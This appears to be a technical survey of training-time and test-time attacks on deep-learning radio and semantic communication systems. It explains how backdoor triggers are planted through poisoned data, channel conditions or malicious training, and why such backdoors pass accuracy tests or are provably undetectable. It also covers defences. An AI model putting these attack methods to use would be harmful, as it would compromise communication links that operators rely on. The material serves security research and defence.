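# Detecting and mitigating stealthy training-time and test-time attacks on deep learning communication systems

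## Learned communication systems and the attacks on them

A deep learning communication system is a radio link, or part of one, that uses trained neural networks for work engineers used to specify by hand. Some networks sit only at the receiver and recognise the type of incoming signal. Others form both ends of the link, with one network turning a photograph into radio samples and another turning the received samples back into a photograph or into a decision such as "stop sign". Engineers use the term semantic communication when the training aims to preserve the meaning of the source, or the information a task needs from it, instead of every bit.

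An attacker can corrupt a deep learning communication system's training examples, train it to respond to a hidden pattern, or leave training alone and disturb the signal later. Such attacks are hard to notice because the system still works for nearly all of its traffic. In *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress that the received meaning can be wrong while bit error rates and packet delivery stay normal, so the metrics operators already monitor may not reveal the attack. Encryption does not solve this problem, because a corrupted decoder is inside the protected link. Ordinary digital encryption is also hard to apply to systems that map a picture straight to a radio signal, according to Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*. They note that many prototypes of such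 systems work, but that security problems must be solved before the systems are sold.

### One image through the link

A conventional link sends an image in separate stages. A compression program such as JPEG shrinks the file, an error-correcting code adds redundancy, and a modulator maps the bits to radio samples. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission* (Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz, 2018) replaced all of these stages with joint source-channel coding (JSCC), using two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, that are trained together.

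*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that transmits images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The encoder extracts visual features through four convolutional layers and compresses them into a latent vector of 200 numbers. These numbers are paired to form 100 I/Q samples, each a complex number that sets the amplitude and phase of the radio wave at one moment. The transmitter scales the samples to a set average power and sends them.

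The standard model of what happens in the air is

y = Hx + n

where x is the vector of transmitted samples, H is the channel gain and n is random noise. With one antenna at each end and a channel that holds steady while the image is sent, H shrinks to a single complex number h, which scales and rotates every sample alike. Suppose a sample leaves the antenna as 0.6 + 0.8i, the gain is 0.5 and the noise happens to be 0.05 − 0.02i. The receiver gets 0.35 + 0.38i. In the system of Sagduyu and colleagues two transmitters share the channel, so the receiver gets h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + n and has to recover both pictures from the sum.

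For each transmitter, the receiver runs two networks on the same received samples. A reconstruction decoder rebuilds the image, and a label decoder, the system's task classifier, scores each of the ten classes and picks the highest. The label decoder does not take the reconstructed image as input, so the same transmission can produce an accurate image and a wrong label.

### Training through a simulated channel

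The designer puts a simulated channel between the encoder and decoder, as a layer with no adjustable weights, and trains the whole chain as one network. Each training step sends a batch of images forward, measures the error at the output, and works backwards through the chain, including the channel, to find how every weight should change. For y = hx + n, the derivative of y with respect to x is the gain h, because the noise n is constant once drawn. The decoder's error signal therefore reaches the encoder scaled by h. *Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the backward pass through the channel trivial when the channel only adds Gaussian noise. Other channels also work if their formulas are differentiable.

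The error that Sagduyu and colleagues minimise for each transmitter is, with their weights filled in,

L = CE + 5·‖ŝ − s‖² + (1 − SSIM) − PSNR

In this loss, s is the original image and ŝ is the reconstructed one. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the label decoder gives to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The other terms penalise poor image reconstruction.

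This gives an attacker more to alter than the training images. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* that the simulated gain and noise enter every gradient. The decoder therefore learns the channel conditions along with the images. An attacker who can alter the simulation and the training targets can influence the weights without changing any input image.

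### Measuring the link

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average signal power P with the noise power σ²:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(P/σ²)

A signal power of 1 and a noise power of 0.01 give a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. At −15 dB, where Wan and colleagues trigger one of their backdoors, the noise is about 32 times as powerful as the signal.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares the redrawn picture with the original, pixel by pixel:

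PSNR = 10·log₁₀(MAX²/MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean squared error. With a MAX of 255, an MSE of 65 gives a PSNR of 30 dB. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that lowered the PSNR of ordinary photographs from 34.93 to 34.18 dB. Although this drop looks small, it corresponds to a rise of about 19 per cent in squared error. A viewer without a clean system for comparison would still be unlikely to suspect anything.

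The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. If the two images have mean brightness m and m′, variances v and v′, and covariance k, then

SSIM = (2mm′ + c₁)(2k + c₂) / [(m² + m′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂)]

with two small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Take an image with a mean brightness of 100 and brighten every pixel by 10. The PSNR is only 28 dB, yet the SSIM stays above 0.99, because the pattern is intact. Halve the contrast around the same mean and the SSIM falls to about 0.8. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues report both measures, on the ground that SSIM better matches the quality people perceive.

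### The simpler case: a network that only labels signals

A modulation classifier only identifies the modulation scheme of a received signal. The network in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) takes 128 I/Q samples and returns one of 11 labels. It does not reconstruct an image, and no encoder is trained with it across a channel. Training changes only the classifier's weights, using examples that already include simulated channel effects.

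The classifier reached 87.4 per cent accuracy overall, but only about half its answers were right at −6 dB. Even at +18 dB it sometimes mistook 8PSK for QPSK, another phase-based scheme, because a short stretch of an 8PSK signal can be identical to a QPSK one. Since a classifier makes some errors even when it has not been attacked, a single wrong label is poor evidence of an attack.

An attacker on such a classifier has to change one decision. In a semantic system, the attacker may need the receiver to reconstruct an entire target image despite noise and compression, while all other images are still transmitted correctly. Yang and colleagues argue that backdoor methods designed for classifiers therefore work poorly in semantic systems.

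### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, sort attacks by the time at which the attacker acts.

| Attack | At training time | At test time | Where the errors appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Attacker corrupts data, labels or training updates | Attacker does nothing | On ordinary inputs |
| Evasion | Attacker does nothing | Attacker adds a small disturbance designed to mislead the trained model | On disturbed inputs |
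| Backdoor (Trojan) | Attacker teaches the model to link a trigger with a chosen output | Trigger appears in the input, the signal or the channel | Only when the trigger is present |

Poisoning and backdoor attacks overlap in practice, since attackers usually plant backdoors through poisoned data. An evasion attacker needs no access to training but needs some knowledge of the trained model. In radio, the attacker often gets this knowledge by observing the target's behavior and training a substitute model on those observations, then uses the substitute to work out the disturbance.

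A backdoor attack needs both poisoned training data and a trigger at test time. In *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) sent handwritten digits over a simulated link and used a plus sign covering 9 of 784 pixels as the trigger. Adding the plus sign at test time was ineffective when no training image had carried it. When a quarter of the training data carried the plus sign and a false label, the attack turned one digit into another 90 per cent of the time on average, and between 80 and 99 per cent depending on the pair of digits.

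The test-time half of the attack has to match what the model learned in training. In the 2026 experiments of Sagduyu and colleagues, the trigger was a faint radio waveform laid over the legitimate signal. When its timing offset differed from the one used in training, the attack's success dropped almost to the level of guessing. The attacker could avoid this by varying the offset during training. With five possible offsets, the attack kept about 95 per cent of its original success, and with ten, about 92 per cent.

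A backdoor needs its trigger at test time, but the attacker does not have to transmit it. Wan and colleagues trained a decoder to output a chosen image whenever the channel had a certain noise level or a certain kind of fading. A vehicle driving from open country into dense streets could encounter such fading and activate the backdoor. An attacker could also activate it deliberately by raising the noise with a jammer.

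Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) measure how a backdoored model behaves without and with the trigger. If a model labels 9,500 of 10,000 untouched test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 95 per cent. A backdoored model can score as well as one without a backdoor, because untouched images carry no trigger. If 904 of 1,000 test images with the trigger receive the attacker's label, the ASR is 90.4 per cent.

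An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline. With ten equally common classes, random guessing picks the target label 10 per cent of the time. A model that classifies every image correctly also scores 10 per cent if the count includes images that truly belong to the target class, so the 2022 digit experiments excluded them.

Attacks on image reconstruction also need a criterion for success. Wan and colleagues pass the output to a separate classifier. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the SSIM between the output and the attacker's target image reaches a threshold, which they set three standard deviations below the average SSIM between ordinary outputs and the target. Taken literally, this would count nearly every ordinary output as a successful attack. They probably meant three standard deviations above the average, but the formula leaves some doubt about their reported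 ASR of 99.96 per cent.

Research on these attacks began with signal classifiers. Gu and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a sticky note on a stop sign could trigger a backdoor in an image classifier, and in 2019 Davaslioglu and Sagduyu planted a backdoor in a modulation classifier, using small phase shifts as the trigger. Others later attacked device authentication and antenna beam selection. The 2022 digit experiments extended backdoors to semantic systems, where the attacker's goal was still a wrong label. Later attacks targeted the reconstructed image. Defences have developed more slowly. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no method designed for backdoors in semantic communication, although Wan and colleagues had outlined a check the year before. Much of the evidence on defence therefore comes from image classification.

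### What the defender still controls

Every defence assumes that the attacker cannot reach some part of the system. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tabulates which parts these are when datasets, training platforms or finished models come from third parties. The table below merges the last two cases and adds two that matter in radio networks.

| Threat model | Trusted data | Training process | Weights | Input at test time |
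|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered dataset | Often none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsourced training | Perhaps a small clean set | No | Only if the model arrives as files | Yes |
| Dishonest participant in shared training | Often none at the server | Only the rule for combining updates | Yes, for the shared model | Only where the defender also runs the model |
| Transmitter nearby | Yes, unless recorded over the air | Yes | Yes | Only after reception |

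When an attacker tampers with the dataset, the defender may still control training but not know about the attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) makes the strict assumption that the defender runs the training, has no extra samples, and cannot tell whether the data is poisoned. Methods that start by comparing suspect data with a clean reference set cannot be used in this setting.

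A user who outsources training either hands data and instructions to a cloud platform, which can quietly change both, or downloads a model that somebody else has trained. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also lists model transfer as a weak point, since an attacker can forge parts of the model in transit. A defender who has the weights can inspect them or briefly retrain the model on a small trusted dataset. If the model is available only through a remote interface, the defender can work only with the input. Yang and colleagues design their defence for this case and assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data.

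Li and colleagues observe that defences built for a weak defender also work for a stronger one. By that reasoning, an input filter is the most widely usable defence, though it also has the least information available to it.

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send weight updates to a server, which combines them. The attacker is one of these devices. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls this case very challenging, because the server may not be allowed to see any training or test data, which federated learning is meant to keep private. Cooperative spectrum sensing, in which several receivers report whether a frequency is in use, has a similar weakness because a dishonest receiver can send false reports.

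An attacker with only a nearby transmitter has the least access, but still enough for evasion. Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) note that a radio attacker cannot edit the receiver's input and can only add a transmission, which passes through its own channel. The receiver then gets Hx + n plus the attacker's signal, faded and rotated in ways the attacker may not be able to predict.

Access to the radio channel alone is probably not enough to plant a backdoor. In the over-the-air attack that Sagduyu and colleagues published in 2026, the attacker transmits the trigger during training, but the training objective also replaces the true label with the attacker's target whenever the trigger is transmitted. A radio transmission cannot change a label stored at the receiver, so the attack as formulated also requires control of the labels or the training code. A defender who keeps both secure therefore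 blocks it.

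## Why a backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests

Before deploying a trained network, an operator normally measures its accuracy on labelled examples held out from training. A backdoor attacker plans for this test and wants the backdoored model to match a clean model's accuracy.

### The first wireless Trojan

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, considered a receiver that authenticates transmitters by their modulation and admits only those using one scheme. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, credit this work with the first backdoor attack on radio communications.

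The data came from the public collection that O'Shea and colleagues had used, with 1,000 recordings of each modulation scheme at every SNR from −20 to 18 dB. In the main experiment the classifier separated two schemes, QAM16 and 8PSK. The attacker took some QAM16 training recordings, rotated every I/Q sample in them by a fixed angle θ, and changed their labels to 8PSK:

I′ = I·cos θ + Q·sin θ

Q′ = −I·sin θ + Q·cos θ

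For example, rotating the sample (0.6, 0.8) by 10 degrees gives roughly (0.73, 0.68). Its amplitude is still 1, so the signal power does not change. At test time the attacker applies the same rotation to a QAM16 signal before transmitting it. The attacker needs access to the training data, perhaps through a shared database, but does not need to see the trained model or know the channel.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu measured three quantities:

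A₁ = P(true label | clean signal, model trained on clean data)

A₂ = P(true label | clean signal, model trained on poisoned data)

A₃ = P(target label | triggered signal, model trained on poisoned data)

The attacker wants a high attack success rate (A₃) and wants the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs (A₂) to stay close to that of a clean model (A₁). An operator who buys the poisoned model can measure only A₂, because measuring A₁ requires a clean model and measuring A₃ requires the trigger.

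With 100 poisoned recordings, A₃ averaged over 50 repetitions exceeded 90 per cent at every SNR. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe those 100 recordings as 10 per cent of all samples, which matches the 1,000 QAM16 recordings available at each SNR. Elsewhere they describe 48 recordings as 6 per cent, which matches the 800 left for training after a fifth were set aside for testing. On that count, 100 recordings would be 12.5 per cent.

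In the plot of clean accuracy for 400 poisoned recordings, A₂ stayed very close to A₁. With 100, the damage was presumably no greater. The attack success figure is most informative at the higher SNRs, because at −20 dB the noise is 100 times as powerful as the signal, and a two-class model that has learned nothing can reach 100 per cent attack success by classifying every signal as 8PSK.

Later attacks need a lower poisoning rate. Salmi and Bogucka reran the 2019 method at 8 dB on 11 modulation schemes and needed a poisoning rate of 12 per cent for about 95 per cent success. Their own attack reached the same success rate with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent.

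### Two goals in one training run

The attacker's goal can be written as a loss with one term for triggered inputs and one for clean inputs:

J(f) = λ·E[ℓ(f(T(x)), t)] + E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, x an input, y its true label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and t the attacker's target label. The function ℓ penalises wrong answers, E is the average over inputs, and λ sets the weight of the trigger term. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the clean term is the error rate on ordinary inputs, which is what an acceptance test estimates. Training uses the smoother cross-entropy loss instead, but a model that does well on one usually does well on the other. Minimising J therefore also tends to improve the model's score on the acceptance test.

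In the 2019 attack, the victim does this work. Suppose N training recordings include N_p poisoned ones. The victim's average training loss is

(N_p/N)·(mean loss on poisoned recordings) + (1 − N_p/N)·(mean loss on clean recordings)

This is the attacker's objective up to a constant factor. Poisoning 100 of 2,000 recordings gives the trigger a weight of 0.05 and clean performance a weight of 0.95, and the victim's own training software then optimizes for both.

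*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model by the same two aims. The model must give the target label on triggered inputs with probability at least 1 − ε_atk, and its error rate on clean inputs may exceed that of a well-trained model by at most c. The attacker chooses c small enough that the extra errors go unnoticed.

The two terms conflict only where clean inputs resemble triggered ones. Suppose the channel rotated each recording by a random angle, spread evenly over the full circle. Rotating the recordings by a further 10 degrees as a trigger would not change their distribution. A classifier that assigned 90 per cent of the triggered QAM16 recordings to 8PSK would therefore do the same with the clean ones, and its clean accuracy would collapse. Since clean accuracy held up in the 2019 experiments, the phases in that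 dataset cannot have been spread so evenly. Varied phases should make this trigger harder to plant, but when Davaslioglu and Sagduyu imposed random rotations as a defence, their classifier lost much of its clean accuracy.

### How large a test would have to be

Even a careful attack may lower accuracy slightly, and a large enough test would in principle reveal the drop. Sagduyu and colleagues report that their 2026 attack on two transmitters sharing a channel lowered average accuracy by only 0.07%. They do not say whether this is in percentage points or a relative change. The calculation below treats it as percentage points and assumes a clean accuracy of 80%.

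If a model is right with probability p, its measured accuracy on n independent inputs has a standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 10,000, the size of the standard CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. The drop in accuracy to be detected is less than a fifth of that.

To compare a suspect model with a clean one on separate test sets, the tester has to allow for chance variation in both scores. The number of inputs needed for each model is approximately

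n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where δ is the difference to be detected. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.0007, n is about 5.1 million per model, 85 times the whole CIFAR-10 collection of 60,000 images. If the 0.07% is a relative change, the drop is only 0.056 points and n rises to 8 million. If the tester somehow knew the clean accuracy exactly, 2.6 million inputs to the suspect model would be enough.

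With 10,000 images per model, the test would flag the backdoored model about 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a clean model.

A radio tester could try to enlarge a small test set by sending each image many times over fresh channel noise. Repeated trials of the same image are not independent, because an image that is hard to classify stays hard. Repetition averages out the channel noise but not the error that comes from which images happen to be in the set. Miller found that ignoring such grouping in a reading test for language models made the standard error appear to be a third of its true size.

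A paired test, which runs both models on the same inputs, needs far fewer of them. Inputs that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share d of inputs, the requirement becomes approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d/δ²

For d = 0.02, this is 320,000 inputs. The tester also needs a second model trained in the same way on unpoisoned data, and anyone who had that model could use it instead of the suspect one. Even a confirmed accuracy gap of 0.07 points between the two models would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because two training runs on unpoisoned data also differ slightly in accuracy when they start from different random weights.

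Some backdoors are easier to detect. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 1.5 and 8.5 points. Under the assumptions above, a tester would need about 11,000 images per model to detect the smaller loss and about 350 to detect the larger one. The tester would still need to know what the clean model would have scored.

### Why testers rarely meet the trigger

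A tester might instead hope to stumble on the trigger. If a share q of ordinary inputs happens to activate the backdoor, the chance of meeting at least one of them in m random tests is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If the probability q that an ordinary test input triggers the backdoor is one in a million, the chance of triggering it at least once in 10,000 tests is about 1 per cent. Even if that happens, the tester sees one more wrong label among the roughly 2,000 that a model with 80 per cent accuracy produces anyway, and has no reason to single it out.

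Test data from a poisoned source can raise a backdoored model's measured accuracy. Suppose an attacker poisons a database before it is split into training and test sets, and 50 of the 1,000 test recordings carry both the trigger and the false label. A backdoored model with a 90 per cent attack success rate gives the false label on 45 of these, and the test counts all 45 as correct. A clean two-class model with 80 per cent accuracy gives the false label on only about 10, if the trigger's rotation does not confuse it. The backdoored model therefore gains 3.5 percentage points over the clean one, and a tester choosing between them would pick the backdoored model.

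Random testing works better when the trigger occurs in normal use. Wan and colleagues' decoder responded to a noise level or a type of fading, so a test that covered that channel condition would activate the backdoor. A tester who suspected a phase rotation could try every angle in one-degree steps, which takes only 360,000 classifications for 1,000 recordings. But the tester has to guess the kind of trigger first, and if it is a fixed waveform of 100 complex numbers, there are far too many possible waveforms to try.

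People can sometimes find a trigger in an image by looking. For example, they can see a sticker on a stop sign and notice that the sign is labeled as a speed limit. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu argue that triggers in radio signals are much harder to see, because noise and channel effects are fairly random and high sampling rates produce more data than anyone can inspect.

A rough calculation suggests that someone inspecting the training data would struggle to notice a 10-degree phase rotation used as a trigger. At an SNR of 10 dB, noise alone shifts the phase of a typical sample by about 13 degrees in either direction. Averaging over the 128 samples of a recording would reduce the error to about 1 degree, but the inspector would still need to know the signal's correct phase, and the channel has already rotated the whole recording by an unknown angle. The false label is also hard to spot, because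 few people could tell a noisy plot of QAM16 from one of 8PSK. Checking the received SNR does not help, because the rotation does not change it.

### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors evade every practical test, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier and then sells applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

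In their definition, a malicious trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that receives the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A behaves almost identically on h̃ and on an honestly trained classifier h:

|P(A(h) = 1) − P(A(h̃) = 1)| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here A outputs 1 when it raises an alarm, and n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

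What the trainer can achieve depends on how much of the model the tester can see. In the black-box case, the tester can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. The theorem then covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

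The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The backdoored classifier gives the original answer unless the input contains a valid signature, which lets the attacker choose the output. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so both models get the same score on any accuracy test the tester can devise. In a simplified version of the construction, a random input passes the hidden check with probability 2^(−n), which is less than one in 10³⁰ for n = 100. Someone who can read the network's structure might still notice the added check.

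In the white-box case, the tester sees all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability here only for particular kinds of model. The main one is a network of random Fourier features, which has a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The notation ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The malicious trainer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect. This flips the sign of every term, which flips the classification unless the input was extremely close to the decision boundary.

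The trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. To notice that the resulting gᵢ are not normally distributed, a tester would have to solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this construction with two standard numerical libraries, showing that ordinary tools are enough to plant the backdoor. Their statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no evidence of a difference between the backdoored and clean models. Whether the backdoor can evade every other efficient test still depends on the lattice assumption, which they did not examine.

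### Limits of the theorem

The white-box proofs do not cover the deep, fully trained networks used in radio receivers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that these proofs apply to very specific algorithms, and extends undetectable backdoors to networks that contain deliberately scrambled code. Choudhary and colleagues extend them to pre-trained image classifiers under a different hardness assumption.

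Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that in the lattice-based construction of 2022, an attacker without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the planted one. That backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over an ordinary evasion attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen. Their backdoor instead makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

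The attacker has to add the exact vector k to the receiver's input, but radio transmission scales and rotates the signal, an obstacle that the 2022 proofs do not address. If ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 20.5 and the channel weakens the attacker's signal by 2 per cent, the product becomes 20.09. The cosine then moves by almost a whole number of turns and keeps its sign. The attacker would therefore need a very accurate estimate of the channel. The signature construction might be less sensitive, since Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make it tolerate some disturbance.

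More important for defence, the theorem applies only to a malicious trainer, not to an attacker who can alter only the data, as in the 2019 Trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and Davaslioglu and Sagduyu did separate clean from poisoned signals by clustering the classifier's internal activations.

Operators who train the model themselves, with trusted code and trusted random numbers, also prevent this attack. Those who outsource the computation could demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed program. The proof must also cover the random numbers, and producing it takes considerably more work than training alone. The proof is less useful when the operator is paying for expertise and has no agreed program to check against.

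A defender can also check whether an input is a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker alters a function on at most a fraction ε of inputs, including one randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives either the altered function with its trigger or the original function with an ordinary input, and has to tell which. One strategy is to learn the function afresh from random examples, use the result to predict the input's label, and reject the input if the received function's output differs.

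With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, where VC is the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. A rare trigger is therefore easier to catch in this game, even though random testing almost never finds it, because nearly all the examples the defender learns from are unaltered. With realistic computing power, defence is possible for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently but, under cryptographic assumptions, impossible for general polynomial-size circuits. The result also requires the attack to work for a random trigger, whereas a radio attacker can choose a convenient one.

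It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They illustrate the method with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of its inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The program never receives x and y together, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the sum x + y. The chance that at least one of the three calls goes wrong is at most 45 per cent, so a majority vote over many random choices of u is very unlikely to be wrong.

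For machine learning models, the proofs require the true labels to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Modulation types and image classes have no obvious pattern of this kind. The 2022 paper proposes a more general method that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input.

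## Triggers in the source data, the transmitted signal and the channel

In a communication system, an attacker can draw a trigger on a picture before the encoder compresses it, or add one to the radio signal on its way to the receiver. A property of the channel, such as its noise level, can also act as the trigger. Adding noise to an input can mask a trigger only if the input contains it. Similarly, a filter that examines pictures at the camera cannot catch a waveform added during transmission, although it may catch a patch drawn on a picture.

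### Patterns in the source image

The semantic Trojan that Sagduyu and colleagues built in 2022 uses a bright plus sign in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit as its trigger. In this system, unlike their 2026 one, the classifier works from the reconstructed image. The plus sign can therefore change the label only if it survives encoding (784 pixel values into 75 channel uses), channel noise and decoding.

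The attack success rate rose with the SNR (varied from 0 to 10 dB) and the number of channel uses (varied from 25 to 100), because a more faithful reconstruction contains a clearer plus sign. Extra channel uses improved accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that a designer should use no more power and no more channel uses than ordinary images need. That would weaken a small trigger of this kind, but it would also remove the margin that protects the link when the channel gets worse.

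The poisoning rate of 25 per cent in these experiments is probably the share of one digit's images that the attacker altered, rather than the share of all training images. The attacker relabels images of a single digit, for example labelling fours as nines, and each digit makes up only about a tenth of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in the experiments. The altered images therefore cannot be a quarter of the whole collection, and on this reading they would be about 2.5 per cent of it. Higher rates made the attack more successful, but the model then began to misread fours that had no plus sign.

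*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications* (Zhou, Hu and Qian, 2024) introduces BASS (backdoor attack on semantic symbols), which targets the reconstructed image rather than its label. The attack puts a small square on the input image and makes the receiver reconstruct a handwritten 5, whatever the transmitter sent.

BASS exploits the way training data is split between the transmitter, which holds the images to send, and the receiver, which holds the images it should recover and their labels. The attacker draws the square on some of the transmitter's images and replaces the receiver's copies of those images with the 5. Ordinary training, which minimises the reconstruction error, then teaches the two networks to turn any image with a square into a 5. Neither end can detect the mismatch, because each holds only half of every pair. At test time,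 the attacker must also draw the square on an image before the transmitter encodes it.

The table gives some of the PSNR values that Zhou and colleagues measured at a compression ratio of 1/4, averaged over SNRs from 1 to 13 dB. The "ordinary" columns compare untouched images with their reconstructions. The "target" columns compare the attacker's 5 with the output for images that contain the square.

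| Poisoning rate | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, target | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.2 dB | 31.0 dB | 27.0 dB | 9.5 dB |
| 10% | 26.0 dB | 26.8 dB | 26.6 dB | 30.7 dB |
| 20% | 25.8 dB | 25.2 dB | 25.2 dB | 33.5 dB |
| 40% | 24.8 dB | 28.7 dB | 24.6 dB | 33.9 dB |

At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the attack worked on digits but failed on photographs, where the PSNR of 9.5 dB means that a typical pixel was wrong by about a third of the full brightness range. It probably failed because a decoder trained on photographs has to learn to produce a 5 from the poisoned examples alone, while a decoder trained on digits can already produce one. At 10 per cent, the attack also worked on photographs, and the decoder reproduced the 5 with a PSNR about 4 dB higher than for ordinary images.

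Once the system is running, the receiver has little evidence of an attack, because the false 5 is a clean picture that any classifier will label a 5. The clearest evidence is in the receiver's training data, which contains many copies of one image. If the attacker poisons 10 per cent of MNIST's 60,000 training images, 6,000 of them become the same 5. Zhou and colleagues note that a search for near-identical samples would find these copies, so the attacker has to keep the poisoning rate low. They also describe a way to remove the backdoor by pruning the encoder.

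### One trigger with four outcomes

A BASS attacker who wants a second false picture has to plant a second backdoor. SemBugger, the attack that Yang and colleagues published in 2026, selects among four false pictures by changing the strength of a single trigger. A separate neural network, the trigger generator, computes a faint pattern Δ(x) to suit each image x. The attacker then feeds the transmitter

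x + (k/4)·Δ(x), with k = 1, 2, 3 or 4

and the receiver reconstructs the k-th target picture.

The attacker trains the generator and the communication system together, on a loss with four parts:

- the error between the output for each triggered image and its target
- the reconstruction error on ordinary images
- the visible difference between an image with the trigger and the same image without it
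- a penalty when the encoder gives triggered and ordinary images similar latent vectors

The attack adds terms to the training loss and runs the generator inside the training loop, so someone who can only tamper with a dataset could not carry it out in this form. Yang and colleagues assume that the victim gets the system from an outside training service, or that somebody modifies it after training.

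At an SNR of 25 dB, the attack success rate exceeded 99.9 per cent for all 20 combinations of five communication systems and four datasets. At 5 dB, it was between 94 and 98 per cent. These figures depend on the success threshold whose formula is in doubt. Yang and colleagues put the average PSNR loss on ordinary images at 1.19 dB, but the 20 losses in their table average 1.37 dB, a rise of about 37 per cent in squared error.

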